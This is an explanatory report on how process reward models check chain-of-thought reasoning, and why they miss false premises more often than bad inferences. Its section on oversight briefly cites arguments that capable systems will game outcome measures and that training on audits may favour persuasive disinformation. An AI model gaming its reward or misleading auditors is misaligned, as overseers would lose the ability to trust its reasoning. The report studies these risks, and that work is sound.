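# Supervising Premises Rather Than Inference Steps in Model Reasoning

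## Premises, inferences and the checking of reasoning

Large language models, the systems behind assistants like ChatGPT, usually write out intermediate reasoning before answering a hard question. Researchers call this text a chain of thought and divide it into steps, often a sentence or a line each. People and other programs can check the steps for mistakes, and developers use the results to choose among candidate answers or to train the model further. A step can go wrong because it does not follow from what came before, or because it follows from a false claim. Researchers developed most checking methods on mathematics problems, which supply nearly all the facts needed, so the methods have been applied far more to bad logic than to false claims.

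### Texas and California

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, give a compact example of a false claim with good logic on top of it. Their paper presents REVEAL, a collection of model-written chains of thought that human annotators labelled step by step. The example answers the question of whether California or Texas has the bigger population:

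1. Texas has 39.53 million people.
2. California has 39.24 million people.
3. So Texas has a bigger population than California.
4. So the answer is Texas.

A premise is a claim that a step relies on but does not derive. Steps 1 and 2 supply the premises here. An inference is the move from premises to a conclusion, and step 3 makes one. That inference is valid, since 39.53 is more than 39.24, but the Texas figure is wrong. The U.S. Census Bureau (2021) put the July 2021 population of Texas at 29,527,941 and that of California at 39,237,836, so California is ahead by nearly ten million. The California figure is right, and the error in the Texas figure looks like a single wrong digit.

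According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The Texas argument is valid but unsound. On the dominant view among logicians, validity depends on form alone, so a reader who knows nothing about the United States can confirm step 3 from the page. The reader has to know something about Texas, or look it up, to find the fault in step 1.

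An unsound argument can still end in a true conclusion, which makes false premises harder to catch than the original example suggests. Small changes to the figures and the conclusion show how a check on the final answer and a check on the inference come apart:

| Argument | Fault | Check on the answer | Check on the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 29.53m, California 39.24m, so California is larger | None | Passes | Passes |
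| Texas 39.53m, California 39.24m, so Texas is larger | False premise | Fails | Passes |
| Texas 39.53m, Florida 21.78m, so Texas is larger | False premise | Passes | Passes |
| Texas 29.53m, California 39.24m, so Texas is larger | Invalid inference | Fails | Fails |
| Texas 39.53m, California 39.24m, so California is larger | False premise and invalid inference | Passes | Fails |

In the Florida row, the wrong figure for Texas passes both checks because the inference is valid and the answer is right: Texas does have more people than Florida. Anyone who reuses that figure from the chain of thought elsewhere repeats the error. Checking the answer also requires someone to already know the correct one, which is normal in training but unusual when a person is asking a real question.

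Validity is a standard only for deductive arguments. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* contrasts these with inductive arguments, whose premises make the conclusion more probable without guaranteeing it. Much everyday reasoning is inductive (Texas has been growing quickly, so it will probably keep growing). Someone checking an inductive argument has to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, but a false premise undermines the support in both kinds of argument.

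### Where premises come from

The source of a premise determines where to look to check it. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of methods for judging chains of thought, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish factuality from validity, then divide factuality by source. A step may depend on facts in the user's query or its accompanying documents, or on what they call parametric knowledge, facts the model learned in training that the query does not mention.

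A given premise is one that the question or the documents state or presuppose. If a user asks why Texas has more people than California, the question presupposes something false, and any straightforward explanation will build on it. A false given premise differs from a copying error, which Lee and Hockenmaier illustrate with a document that gives Einstein's birth year as 1879 and a chain of thought that gives it as 1789. Comparing the step with the document reveals that error, but it would not reveal a false statement copied correctly from the document.

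The 39.53 million figure is a premise the model recalled from its training, since the question about Texas and California contained no numbers. Lee and Hockenmaier consider trivia-style facts like this fairly easy to verify with a fact checker that retrieves documents, but they regard subtler common-sense knowledge as an open problem.

A hidden premise is one that a step needs but the text doesn't state. Step 3 needs the premise that the two population figures refer to roughly the same date. If the Texas number were a projection for 2050 and the California number a count from 2021, steps 1 and 2 could be true and step 3 false. Open Education Alberta's *Validity and Soundness*, a textbook chapter, notes that arguments quite often omit a premise they need to be valid, and that a reader can supply it. Calling such a gap a missing premise rather than a bad inference is partly a matter of choice.

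A false conclusion that follows validly from an earlier error is a propagated error. Step 3 is an example, since it is false but validly inferred. A propagated error can also serve as a premise. Step 4 relies on step 3, and a further step might infer that Texas ought to have more seats in the House of Representatives than California. Correcting one digit in step 1 would remove all of these errors. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call this an accumulation error, meaning a step that is valid in isolation but rests on a mistaken earlier one. They use "premise" more narrowly, for the earlier steps that a given step needs, which excludes anything not written in the chain of thought.

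### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Developers train models to reason partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a scoring rule assigns each attempt a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring rule can look at the end of the attempt or at its parts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the reward for an outcome as

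$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x, y) = \text{correct}\}$$

where *x* is the question and *y* the final answer. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it does not, whatever the reasoning looked like. The reward for a process is a total of separate scores, one for each of the *T* steps in the attempt:

$$R_{\text{proc}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Each score *r* depends on the question and everything the model has written up to and including that step. A model trained to produce such scores, from human labels or automated estimates, is a process reward model (PRM). Developers can also prompt a general language model, without special training, to act as a critic model that finds errors in a chain of thought.

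Outcome rewards are easy to compute wherever an answer key exists, but they do not show which step caused a failure. Process rewards do, but they are harder to collect and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, easier to exploit if the developer has specified them badly. The Texas chain of thought shows one way that could happen. An outcome reward gives it no credit because "Texas" is the wrong answer. A process reward that scores each step only on whether its conclusion follows would give it full credit, so training on that reward would give the model no incentive to get the population of Texas right. The cruder outcome reward works better in this case, though the Florida version of the argument would get full credit under both.

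### Why overseers wanted to see the steps

The case for supervising steps came largely from people worried about AI safety. A system can reach a right answer by luck, and one under pressure to produce good-looking results may do so in ways nobody would approve of. Overseers wanted reasoning that a person could follow and endorse, so that they could trust an answer without relying on a record of past successes. This matters most where no such record exists. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022), an essay from the organisation that was building the research assistant Elicit, argues that the outcomes of long-range forecasts and policy decisions arrive too late or never, so there may be nothing but the process to supervise. It also argues that sufficiently capable systems will eventually game whatever outcome measures do exist. The essay makes little claim to originality and gives most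 of the credit for any new ideas to the researchers Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato.

The essay's examples depend heavily on premises. Archaeologists trust their estimate of the age of the first stone tools because they can reason from the age of the surrounding sediment, which they estimate from the magnetic record in its minerals. This reasoning is reliable only if the facts about the sediment are right. In another example, a procedure for deciding whether to take iron supplements, most of the questions concern the quality of the evidence: whether a study was a randomised trial, whether its participants resembled the person asking, and whether it had glaring flaws. Ought's idea of a good process therefore included checking the quality of the inputs.

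At DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school word problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They believed theirs was the first empirical paper to discuss the distinction. In one of their examples of a right answer with wrong steps, a man uses six face masks a day, and the question is how many he uses every two days. The model correctly answered twelve, but its working included the false premise that "there are 2 days in a day", which a check of the answer alone would miss.

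OpenAI followed in May 2023 with work on competition mathematics, which it announced in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*. The full paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Hunter Lightman and colleagues, came with PRM800K, a large public set of human judgements on individual steps. The announcement said process supervision had an "important alignment benefit" because it trains a model directly to produce a chain of thought that humans endorse. It also described logical mistakes as "often called hallucinations", a word that many people would now use first for invented facts. Blurring the two meanings did little harm in mathematics, but OpenAI said nobody knew how far the results would carry over to other fields.

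There were good reasons to start with mathematics. Answers are easy to mark, and Uesato and colleagues used a single dataset because recruiting annotators with the expertise to judge reasoning is expensive. But a word problem states its own quantities, which nobody can check against outside sources, and the solver has to recall little beyond arithmetic, some theorems and the occasional fact about calendars. Outside mathematics, an annotator may have to investigate a step before endorsing it.

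Human endorsement has weaknesses of its own. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that written steps do not necessarily represent the reasoning inside the network, so a person who approves the text may not be approving the process that produced the answer. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, considers a related scheme in which people audit the steps an AI system proposes to take. Its author expects training on such audits to favour explanations that persuade the auditor, including "outright disinformation in cases where the auditors can't check for themselves". The author offers no experimental evidence for this prediction and considers the problem much less bad than an AI system escaping human control. Still, recalled premises are a natural place for the problem to arise, because an auditor can test an inference by reading it but cannot tell whether a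 confidently stated population figure is right just by reading it.

### What a checked chain of thought establishes

Step-level checking has since become common practice. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls process reward models (PRMs) central to test-time scaling (spending more computation on a question to get a better answer) and to working out which steps deserve credit for a result. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) write that rewarding final answers is still the conventional way to train models for mathematical reasoning, but object that correct answers do not guarantee correct reasoning.

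As written, many definitions of a correct step already rule out false claims. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to look for the first step "where the information expressed is incorrect" or from which the solution could not recover. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow. But definitions differ in how they treat the Texas example. REVEAL's annotators judged logic on the assumption that every stated fact was true, so they would pass step 3; a separate task compared the facts with Wikipedia. The checking prompt in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, tells the checker to reject any step that has incorrect content or builds on a step that does, so only the California figure would pass. Uesato and colleagues marked everything from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, so the whole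 chain of thought would be marked incorrect from its first line. Readers therefore need to know which rule a checker follows to interpret a report that it "verifies each step".

A definition that covers false claims also does not enable a checker to recognise them. *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies models that retrieve documents as they reason, finds that research on PRMs still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct. Reasoning with retrieved documents needs a check on both the logic and whether the evidence supports the claim.

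Confirming every inference in an argument shows that the answer is true if the premises are. This is useful, but a premise may still be false, even when each one is likely to be true. If an argument needs ten premises, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%, however sound the inferences are. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real errors lie in the premises, whether existing checkers notice them, and whether premises can be tested with reasonable effort without rejecting too many true ones.

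## What step-level reward models check and what they miss

Developers usually build a process reward model (PRM) by altering an ordinary language model. Alibaba's Qwen team, for example, started with a model already trained for mathematics and replaced the part that predicts the next word with two small layers that output a single number (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*). The meaning of that number depends on the training examples, so those examples largely determine whether a PRM learns to check premises.

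### From steps to a score

A standard PRM scores a step without access to later ones, and it has nothing to consult except the question, the steps so far and whatever its network retained from training. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) defines the score for step *t* as a probability:

$$r_t = P(\text{step } t \text{ has no error} \mid Q, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

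where *Q* is the question and the *s* terms are the steps so far. Each training step comes with a label *y*, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\left[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right]$$

The loss is small when the score is close to the label and grows steeply as the score approaches the opposite value. If the false Texas figure is labelled 0, the loss is about 2.3 when the PRM scores it 0.9 and about 0.22 when the PRM scores it 0.2. The formula doesn't distinguish a false premise from a bad inference, so the PRM learns to penalise whatever the labels mark as wrong, as far as it can recognise it.

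To choose the best of several complete answers (best-of-N selection), a developer has to combine each answer's step scores into one score, usually by multiplying them or taking the lowest. Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of the Texas argument 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.97. The product is 0.82 and the minimum is 0.90, so the argument does well under both rules. If the PRM had scored step 1 at 0.20 because of the wrong figure, the product would be 0.18 and the minimum 0.20. One bad premise can therefore give the whole answer a low score, provided the PRM scores that premise low. Multiplying also lowers the scores of longer answers, so twenty steps at 0.97 each come to 0.54.

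### Human labels and Monte Carlo labels

Labellers for OpenAI's PRM800K rated each step positive, neutral or negative. According to the instructions in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a neutral step had to be appropriate, reasonable and correct, with only computations that were easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress, and any step that didn't meet the neutral standard was negative. Labellers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution. In the second phase of the project, they stopped at the first negative step.

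A labeller who applied these rules to the Texas argument would know that the answer should be California. Since the comparison in step 3 is fine, the labeller would suspect the two figures, find the error with a quick search, mark step 1 negative and stop. If the argument used Florida instead of California, the answer "Texas" would be right, and nothing would prompt a search. The instructions would still require each step to be correct, but they are written with computations in mind, and a labeller in a hurry might accept the figure of 39.53 million.

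Human labels are expensive, so many developers infer labels from results by Monte Carlo estimation. Zhang and colleagues collected about 500,000 questions with known answers and generated six to eight solutions to each. They then had a model complete each solution eight times from every step. The soft label for a step was the share of continuations that reached the known answer. The hard label was 1 if any continuation reached it and 0 otherwise. They discarded everything after the first step with a label of 0.

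Most continuations from the false Texas figure would put California's population at about 39 million and answer "Texas". If all eight do, step 1 correctly gets a 0 because the final answers are wrong, even though nobody has looked up a population. But suppose each continuation has a 10% chance of answering "California" anyway, perhaps because the model wrongly gives California's population as 41 million. Then there is a chance of 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, that at least one of the eight does so and the false step gets a hard label of 1. In the Florida version, all eight continuations would probably answer "Texas", so the false figure would get a 1 under either rule.

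The method can also mark true premises as wrong. Step 2 gives the correct figure for California, but it follows the false figure for Texas, so continuations from step 2 fail too. It avoids a label of 0 only because steps after the false one are discarded.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) formally defines a step as correct if at least one solution with the right answer contains it, and incorrect otherwise. By that definition, the claim that there are two days in a day, from the face-mask problem of Uesato and colleagues, is a correct step. The definition is convenient for proofs, but it does not depend on whether premises are true.

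A third way to get labels is to have a large language model judge each step. Zhang and colleagues compared all three on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematics solutions in which human experts had marked the first error. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the checker finds the first error and the share of flawless solutions it accepts. PRMs trained on the same 860,000 solutions scored 40.1 with Monte Carlo labels and 46.5 with language-model labels, while one trained on 264,000 samples with human labels scored 56.5. For the PRMs they released, the team kept only solutions on which the Monte Carlo and language-model labels agreed on where the error was.

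*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), a paper on software testing, still uses Monte Carlo labels. Human reviewers corrected 46 of 450 step labels, or about 10%. The paper sets a stricter threshold for the first step of a solution, which counts as correct only if its Monte Carlo score is at least 0.5. That threshold would have kept a single lucky continuation from deciding the Texas label, but it would not have helped with Florida.

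### How many errors get through

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of premise errors with inference errors. The benchmark contains 3,595 solutions written by fifteen language models, and 1,763 of the solutions have an error. The problems cover nine subdomains: physics, chemistry, biology and computer science, plus deductive, inductive, abductive, analogical and mixed logical reasoning. Three annotators located the first error in each solution and named its type. When they disagreed, they saw one another's reasons and could revise their verdicts over two rounds. The team discarded about 15% of the material, mainly because the annotators reached no majority.

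Four of the five error types have specific definitions, and the fifth covers all other errors. A knowledge error introduces an incorrect fact from outside the problem, so it is a false recalled premise. A factual error contradicts the problem statement, for example if John is in New York in the problem but in London in the solution. A computational error is a miscalculation, and a logical error is a conclusion that does not follow from the available information.

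Sun and colleagues tested thirteen PRMs and eleven critic models. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench but averaged only 37.4 across the nine subdomains of LSR-Ben. The best critic, Gemini 3.8 Flash, fell from 83.4 to 63.8, and GPT-5.5 fell from 72.7 to 50.1. The PRM mostly failed by missing errors. In biology, it accepted 94.2% of the flawless solutions but located the error in only 20.4% of the flawed ones.

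For the four best PRMs and the four best critics, the team also broke down the results by type of checker error. Their "FN" is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker accepted every step up to and including the first error. A checker that accepts the false Texas figure but flags step 3 still counts as having missed the error. "FP" is the share in which the checker flagged a good step before the first error. A false alarm ends the test, so a checker that raises many of them has fewer chances to miss an error. In the remaining solutions, the checker located the first error exactly.

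| First error | PRMs: missed | PRMs: early alarm | PRMs: located | Critics: missed | Critics: early alarm | Critics: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 67.2% | 14.1% | 18.7% | 28.9% | 23.8% | 47.3% |
| Factual | 51.2% | 21.7% | 27.1% | 22.1% | 23.8% | 54.1% |
| Computational | 54.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% | 36.3% | 27.9% | 35.8% |
| Logical | 50.5% | 23.8% | 25.7% | 25.1% | 30.0% | 44.9% |
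| Other | 46.8% | 32.2% | 21.0% | 33.1% | 31.7% | 35.2% |

PRMs missed knowledge errors more often than logical errors by almost 17 percentage points, and the gap ranged from about 15 to 20 points across the four PRMs. But they also missed half of the logical errors, so they weren't good judges of logic either.

Critics missed knowledge errors more often than logical errors, but the gap was under 4 points and came mostly from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which missed 32.9% of knowledge errors and 22.8% of logical ones. GPT-5.5 missed 15.5% and 16.5%. Critics identified the exact step containing the error slightly more often for knowledge errors than for logical ones, because they were less likely to flag an earlier step by mistake. Computational errors were their worst category on average, though not for every model. Kimi K2 missed 54.7% of them and DeepSeek V3.2 missed 18.9%.

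Part of the PRMs' gap in these comparisons may reflect the difference between biology and logic puzzles, because nearly all the knowledge errors come from the science problems, while most of the logical errors come from the puzzles. There were also only about 200 knowledge errors. A cleaner test would insert a false fact and a bad inference into the same solution and compare the scores.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, inserted errors into medical reasoning. They took 6,500 questions, each with a correct chain of thought, and had language models produce a corrupted version of each chain using 14 types of error. The results were reviewed by 86 practising physicians. In one example, the corrupted chain contains a made-up result for AFP, a blood test, and later steps rely on it, yet the chain still reaches the correct diagnosis of immature teratoma. As in the Florida argument,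 checking only the conclusion would not reveal the error.

PRMs trained on mathematics did badly on medical questions. Zheng and colleagues reported medical scores only for PRMs that first reproduced their published results on ProcessBench, to rule out faults in the set-up. The three that qualified caught 4.7%, 5.5% and 31.7% of the erroneous steps. A PRM that the team trained on 6,870 similar medical questions caught 75.7% and accepted 95.2% of the correct steps in the corrupted chains. It caught 97.5% of altered numbers and 86.4% of invented findings, but only 67.2% of replaced medical facts. It did little better on contradictions between steps (71.3%) and on reversed cause or time order (73.6%), so replaced facts were among the harder errors after training, but not much harder than these two types.

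The lowest figure, 53.4%, was for steps that lacked a prerequisite, which are close to what this report calls hidden premises. A similar weakness appears in mathematics. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o insert errors into correct PRM800K solutions, which gave 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps. The scores combine success on wrong steps with success on right ones, and random guessing gets 50. PRMs averaged 54.4 on missing prerequisites, compared with 61.5 on statements that contradict established facts. Their difficulty with missing prerequisites is unsurprising, because they score the steps that are written down.

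### Why false premises pass

People who work on PRMs could offer several reasons for the weakness on false premises. The evidence supports some of them better than others.

One explanation is that mathematics problems contain nearly all the facts needed to solve them, so a PRM trained on them gets little practice with false ones. The drop from ProcessBench to LSR-Ben fits this explanation, but PRMs dropped just as far on LSR-Ben's deduction problems, which deliberately exclude outside knowledge. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 36.7 on those problems and 33.6 on biology. Unfamiliar material seems to make PRMs worse at checking inferences as well as facts.

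Broader training has not closed the gap so far. *VersaPRM* (2025) presents a PRM trained on many subjects. Its labelling rule requires everything in a good step to be accurate and verifiable through common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference. That rule covers the Texas figure, which shows that the design of a PRM does not exclude premises. In biology VersaPRM beat the best mathematics PRM by 44.3 to 33.6 with about a ninth of the parameters. But Sun and colleagues found that it still missed 69.6% of knowledge errors and 49.4% of logical ones, the widest gap of the four PRMs.

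Training on more examples with replaced facts does help. Zheng and colleagues trained one medical PRM on a set without any questions containing replaced facts and another on a set of the same size that kept more than half of those questions. The second caught 10 percentage points more of the replaced facts, but the share of flawless chains in which it raised at least one false alarm was 1.3 points higher.

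A better-supported explanation is that PRMs have no source of facts beyond their own memory. In LSR-Ben, a checker can in principle catch factual, computational and logical errors by comparing a step with the rest of the text or redoing a calculation. PRMs missed between 50.5% and 54.7% of each of these three types, but 67.2% of the errors that require outside knowledge. The gap was much smaller for large critic models, which can store many more facts. The results from Song and colleagues are also consistent with this explanation. Claims that contradict established mathematics were among the easier errors for PRMs trained on mathematics, presumably because those PRMs had seen the relevant facts many times. These results don't isolate memory as the cause, which would require testing the same checker with and without a reference source.

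A checker can have the facts available and still not use them. Zheng and colleagues replaced each medical question with an unrelated one from the same source and left the reasoning untouched. A checker that compared the steps with the patient's details should then have rejected many steps it had accepted, but their PRM gave the same verdict on 96.7% of steps. It seems to judge most steps by how they are worded, with little regard to the patient. Wording does hold clues, since a simple classifier that saw one step at a time, without the question, separated wrong steps from right ones well above chance. The PRM's 75.7% may therefore overstate how well it would catch errors that models make naturally, which the benchmark does not include.

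The case against Monte Carlo labels is strong for false premises that leave the answer correct. Zhang and colleagues trained two PRMs from the same starting model, one on Monte Carlo labels from the public Math-Shepherd dataset and the other on PRM800K's human labels, and tested them on ProcessBench solutions with correct answers but wrong steps. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels found an average of 3.8% of the errors, and the one trained on human labels found 38.2%. (The averages weight four problem sets equally, and one has only seven cases.) Several PRMs also gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually holds the answer, in more than 40% of the responses, so under the minimum rule they often score only the answer.

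Still, this explanation covers faulty inferences as well as false premises, since both get a good label if the answer is right. On its own, it therefore does not account for the gap in LSR-Ben. Human labels also left more than 60% of these errors undetected.

The remaining explanation is that PRMs score later steps as if the earlier ones were true, though practice varies. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, does not automatically count a step as wrong because an earlier one was, whereas the formal treatment of step correctness mentioned above counts every step after an error as incorrect. The task in LSR-Ben is to find only the first error, so it needs no rule for scoring later steps.

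Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, take the conditional approach furthest. They build a correct proof from given facts, corrupt one step, and recompute the later steps to be consistent with the error. For most types of error, a symbolic prover then confirms that the corrupted step does not follow from what precedes it. This works well inside a closed logical problem, but not for recalled premises. The question about Texas and California contains no population figures, so neither the true figure for California nor the false one for Texas can be derived from it.

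Chi and Wang's tests also show that the original error is hard to locate when later steps are consistent with it. They gave several critic models 100 reasoning chains of seven to ten steps. Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 82.5% of the chains. GPT-5 classified 86.6% of steps correctly and identified the first error in 57.5% of the chains. In the Texas argument, too, steps 3 and 4 look fine given step 1. Conditional scoring explains why a false premise goes unnoticed after the checker has passed it, but not why the checker passed it in the first place, since the premise gets its own score.

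An error's position may also make it harder to detect. Song and colleagues found that PRMs detected errors better the later they appeared in a solution, while proprietary critic models performed steadily throughout. Recalled facts often appear early because later steps depend on them. Nobody has tested whether their early position accounts for part of the gap.

### High scores for plausible steps

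Part of the trouble with premises is that PRMs tend to score any step too highly if it looks reasonable. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of complete solutions are, because a failed solution usually contains several correct steps before its first error. Cross-entropy training treats each step separately, and the paper argues that this amplifies the imbalance. On PRMBench, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM correctly judged 95.4% of correct steps but only 30.7% of wrong ones. GPT-4o, used as a critic, was more balanced, at 82.9% and 58.2%. Such a PRM would probably overrate a confidently stated population figure with two decimal places.

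Wrongly accepting a step does more lasting damage than wrongly rejecting one. Agrawal and colleagues show this for best-of-N selection with a checker that simply accepts or rejects whole solutions. Let *p* be the share of candidate solutions that are correct and α the share of incorrect ones the checker accepts. If it accepts every correct solution, then as the number of candidates grows, the chance of selecting a correct one approaches

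$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

As the number of candidates grows, the chance of selecting a correct solution levels off at the share of correct solutions among those the checker accepts. If half the candidates are correct and the checker accepts all of those and half of the incorrect ones, the ceiling is 67%. If it accepts only 10% of the incorrect ones, the ceiling rises to 91%. A checker that rejects some correct solutions but never accepts an incorrect one has no such ceiling, though it needs more candidates.

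PRISM, a proposed remedy, trains a PRM on pairs of possible next steps to score the right one above the wrong one. To get enough pairs without new human labels, it takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as wrong for the current position because it comes too soon. This training reduced the share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%. It is an odd way to teach a PRM about premises, though, because many of the "wrong" steps are true statements in the wrong place, so the PRM learns more about order than about truth.

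A developer may not notice any of this from the usual tests. Song and colleagues compared seven PRMs on PRMBench and on best-of-8 selection, where success means picking a correct final answer. The two rankings were essentially unrelated (correlation −0.05). The Math-Shepherd PRM scored 47.0 on PRMBench, below random guessing, yet it selected more correct answers than the Qwen PRM that scored 65.5.

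Replacing the PRM with a strong critic removes most of the gap between knowledge and logic errors, but the critic can also reject sound reasoning more often. Sun and colleagues conclude that critics tend to find too many errors and PRMs too few. Critics flagged an error too early in 28.6% of flawed solutions, against 22.7% for PRMs. Most of that difference comes from GPT-5.5, without which the critics' average falls to about 24%. GPT-5.5 missed few errors but objected to roughly three in ten flawless solutions. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed twice as many knowledge errors as GPT-5.5 but objected to only about one in seven flawless solutions.

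The models produced all those results with extended reasoning switched off. Switching it on raised GPT-5.5's average F1 on LSR-Ben from 50.1 to 58.9 and its biology score from 47.3 to 58.1. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained less than a point on average.

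## How often the error lies in a premise

A weakness in catching false premises would matter little if they were rare. Estimates of the share of errors that lie in a premise range from about a tenth to more than two thirds, and much of that spread comes from differences in how people counted.

### Counting errors

The Texas argument contains three false statements: the population figure in step 1, the comparison in step 3 and the answer in step 4. The first is a bad premise and the other two are errors propagated from it, so the premise share is a third if every false step counts and 100% if only the first error does. Counting only first errors seems fairer here, since one wrong digit caused all three, but it can hide bad inferences in longer chains of thought. If a chain has a false fact in step 2 and an unrelated invalid inference in step 6, only the false fact is counted. Because recalled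 facts often come early, first-error counts probably overstate the premise share somewhat.

Whether errors are counted per step or per chain can change which kind appears more common. Suppose a chain contains eight factual claims, each with a 5% chance of being false, and two inferences, each with a 10% chance of being invalid. Per step, inferences are wrong twice as often as factual claims, but about 34% of such chains will contain a false claim and only 19% an invalid inference, because each chain has more claims than inferences.

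Misreadings of the question are harder to classify. A step that contradicts the problem has a false premise, but a checker can find it by rereading the problem, whereas catching a wrong population figure requires outside knowledge. It is safest to report misreadings and factual errors separately, then give their total.

People who classify errors also differ on which ones they attribute to premises and which to reasoning. Ga and Chang (2025), in *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test*, sorted 36 wrong answers to earth science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had assumed without any basis that an unidentified component "A" was dark energy, and they classified this as a reasoning error, in a category that explicitly includes setting a false premise. GPT-4o had put the extinction of the fusulinids, a group of marine fossils, in the wrong period, and they classified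 that as a knowledge error. Both answers rest on a false premise. The most common errors were misread graphs and diagrams, which could also count as false premises about the material supplied. The share of these 36 errors attributed to premises could therefore be low or high, depending on the definition used.

### Unsupported and false premises in REVEAL

For REVEAL, the source of the Texas example, Jacovi and colleagues collected 1,002 chains of thought from three models that predate GPT-4. The questions came from four datasets and included sports trivia, two-step questions about Wikipedia articles, and estimation problems such as how much water a school uses in a week. Five annotators judged the logic of each chain. In a separate task, annotators compared each factual step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and decided whether a paragraph fully supported the step, partly supported it,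 contradicted it, or did none of these.

In 77.3% of the chains, at least one factual step lacked full support, while only 18.5% had a logically incorrect step. Taken at face value, these figures mean that premises were a problem about four times as often as inferences.

A claim can lack support and still be true, however. Of the 1,979 factual steps, 43.8% had full support and 38.6% had none, while Wikipedia partly supported or contradicted the remaining 17.6%. Jacovi and colleagues looked closely at 40 of the unsupported steps and found that 19 were false. Most of the others were true, but confirming them took background knowledge that the paragraphs did not contain, or the search had returned irrelevant paragraphs. If those 40 steps are typical, the share of factual steps that were unsupported and false is

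$$0.386 \times \frac{19}{40} \approx 0.18$$

That compares with 12.5% of logical steps that were wrong.

The 18% excludes steps that Wikipedia contradicted. The paper does not directly report how many there were, but about 6% of the 3,502 pairs of a step and a paragraph were contradictions. Annotators stopped at the first contradiction, so each one belongs to a different step, which means about 11% of factual steps were contradicted. Including them raises the share of false steps to about 29%, assuming that Wikipedia was right and that partly supported steps were true.

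These figures are rough. With a sample of 40, the true share of false claims among unsupported steps could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 63%, which would put the first estimate between 12% and 24%. The sample also took ten steps from each dataset, although the estimation problems probably produced more than their share of unsupported steps. The main dataset excludes the 18% of chains that had a step on which fewer than three of the five annotators agreed.

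Chains in REVEAL have about two factual steps on average, so if false steps occur independently at the corrected rate of 18% to 29%, between 33% and 49% of chains have at least one. The same calculation for steps without full support gives 81%, close to the 77.3% that Jacovi and colleagues observed, so independence seems a reasonable approximation. By this estimate, chains with a false premise outnumber chains with a bad inference by about two or two and a half to one. Roughly 360 to 570 factual steps were false and at most 187 logical steps were incorrect, so false premises make up at least two thirds of the original errors. But these figures come from old models answering questions that rely heavily on trivia.

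### First errors in science problems

LSR-Ben, the benchmark of science and logic problems, covers newer models and harder questions than REVEAL. The table shows what percentage of the first errors Sun and colleagues recorded were of each type.

| Subject | False outside knowledge | Contradicts the problem | Computation | Logic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 43.5 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
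| Computer science | 27.1 | 21.1 | 3.0 | 39.2 | 9.5 |
| Physics | 19.6 | 12.3 | 18.4 | 44.1 | 5.6 |
| Chemistry | 13.0 | 9.7 | 46.5 | 28.6 | 2.2 |
| Deduction | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 1.0 |
| Induction | 0.0 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 80.7 | 1.5 |
| Analogy | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 93.9 | 0.5 |
| Abduction | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Mixed logic | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 92.5 | 1.5 |

If contradictions of the problem count as premise errors, premises account for 49% of first errors in biology, 48% in computer science, 32% in physics and 23% in chemistry. Logic accounts for 26%, 39%, 44% and 29%, respectively. Across the 754 flawed science solutions, 38% of first errors are in premises and 34% in logic, with most of the rest in computation. If computation counts as inference, inference errors make up 52% and outnumber premise errors. Without misreadings of the problem, the pooled premise share falls to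 26%.

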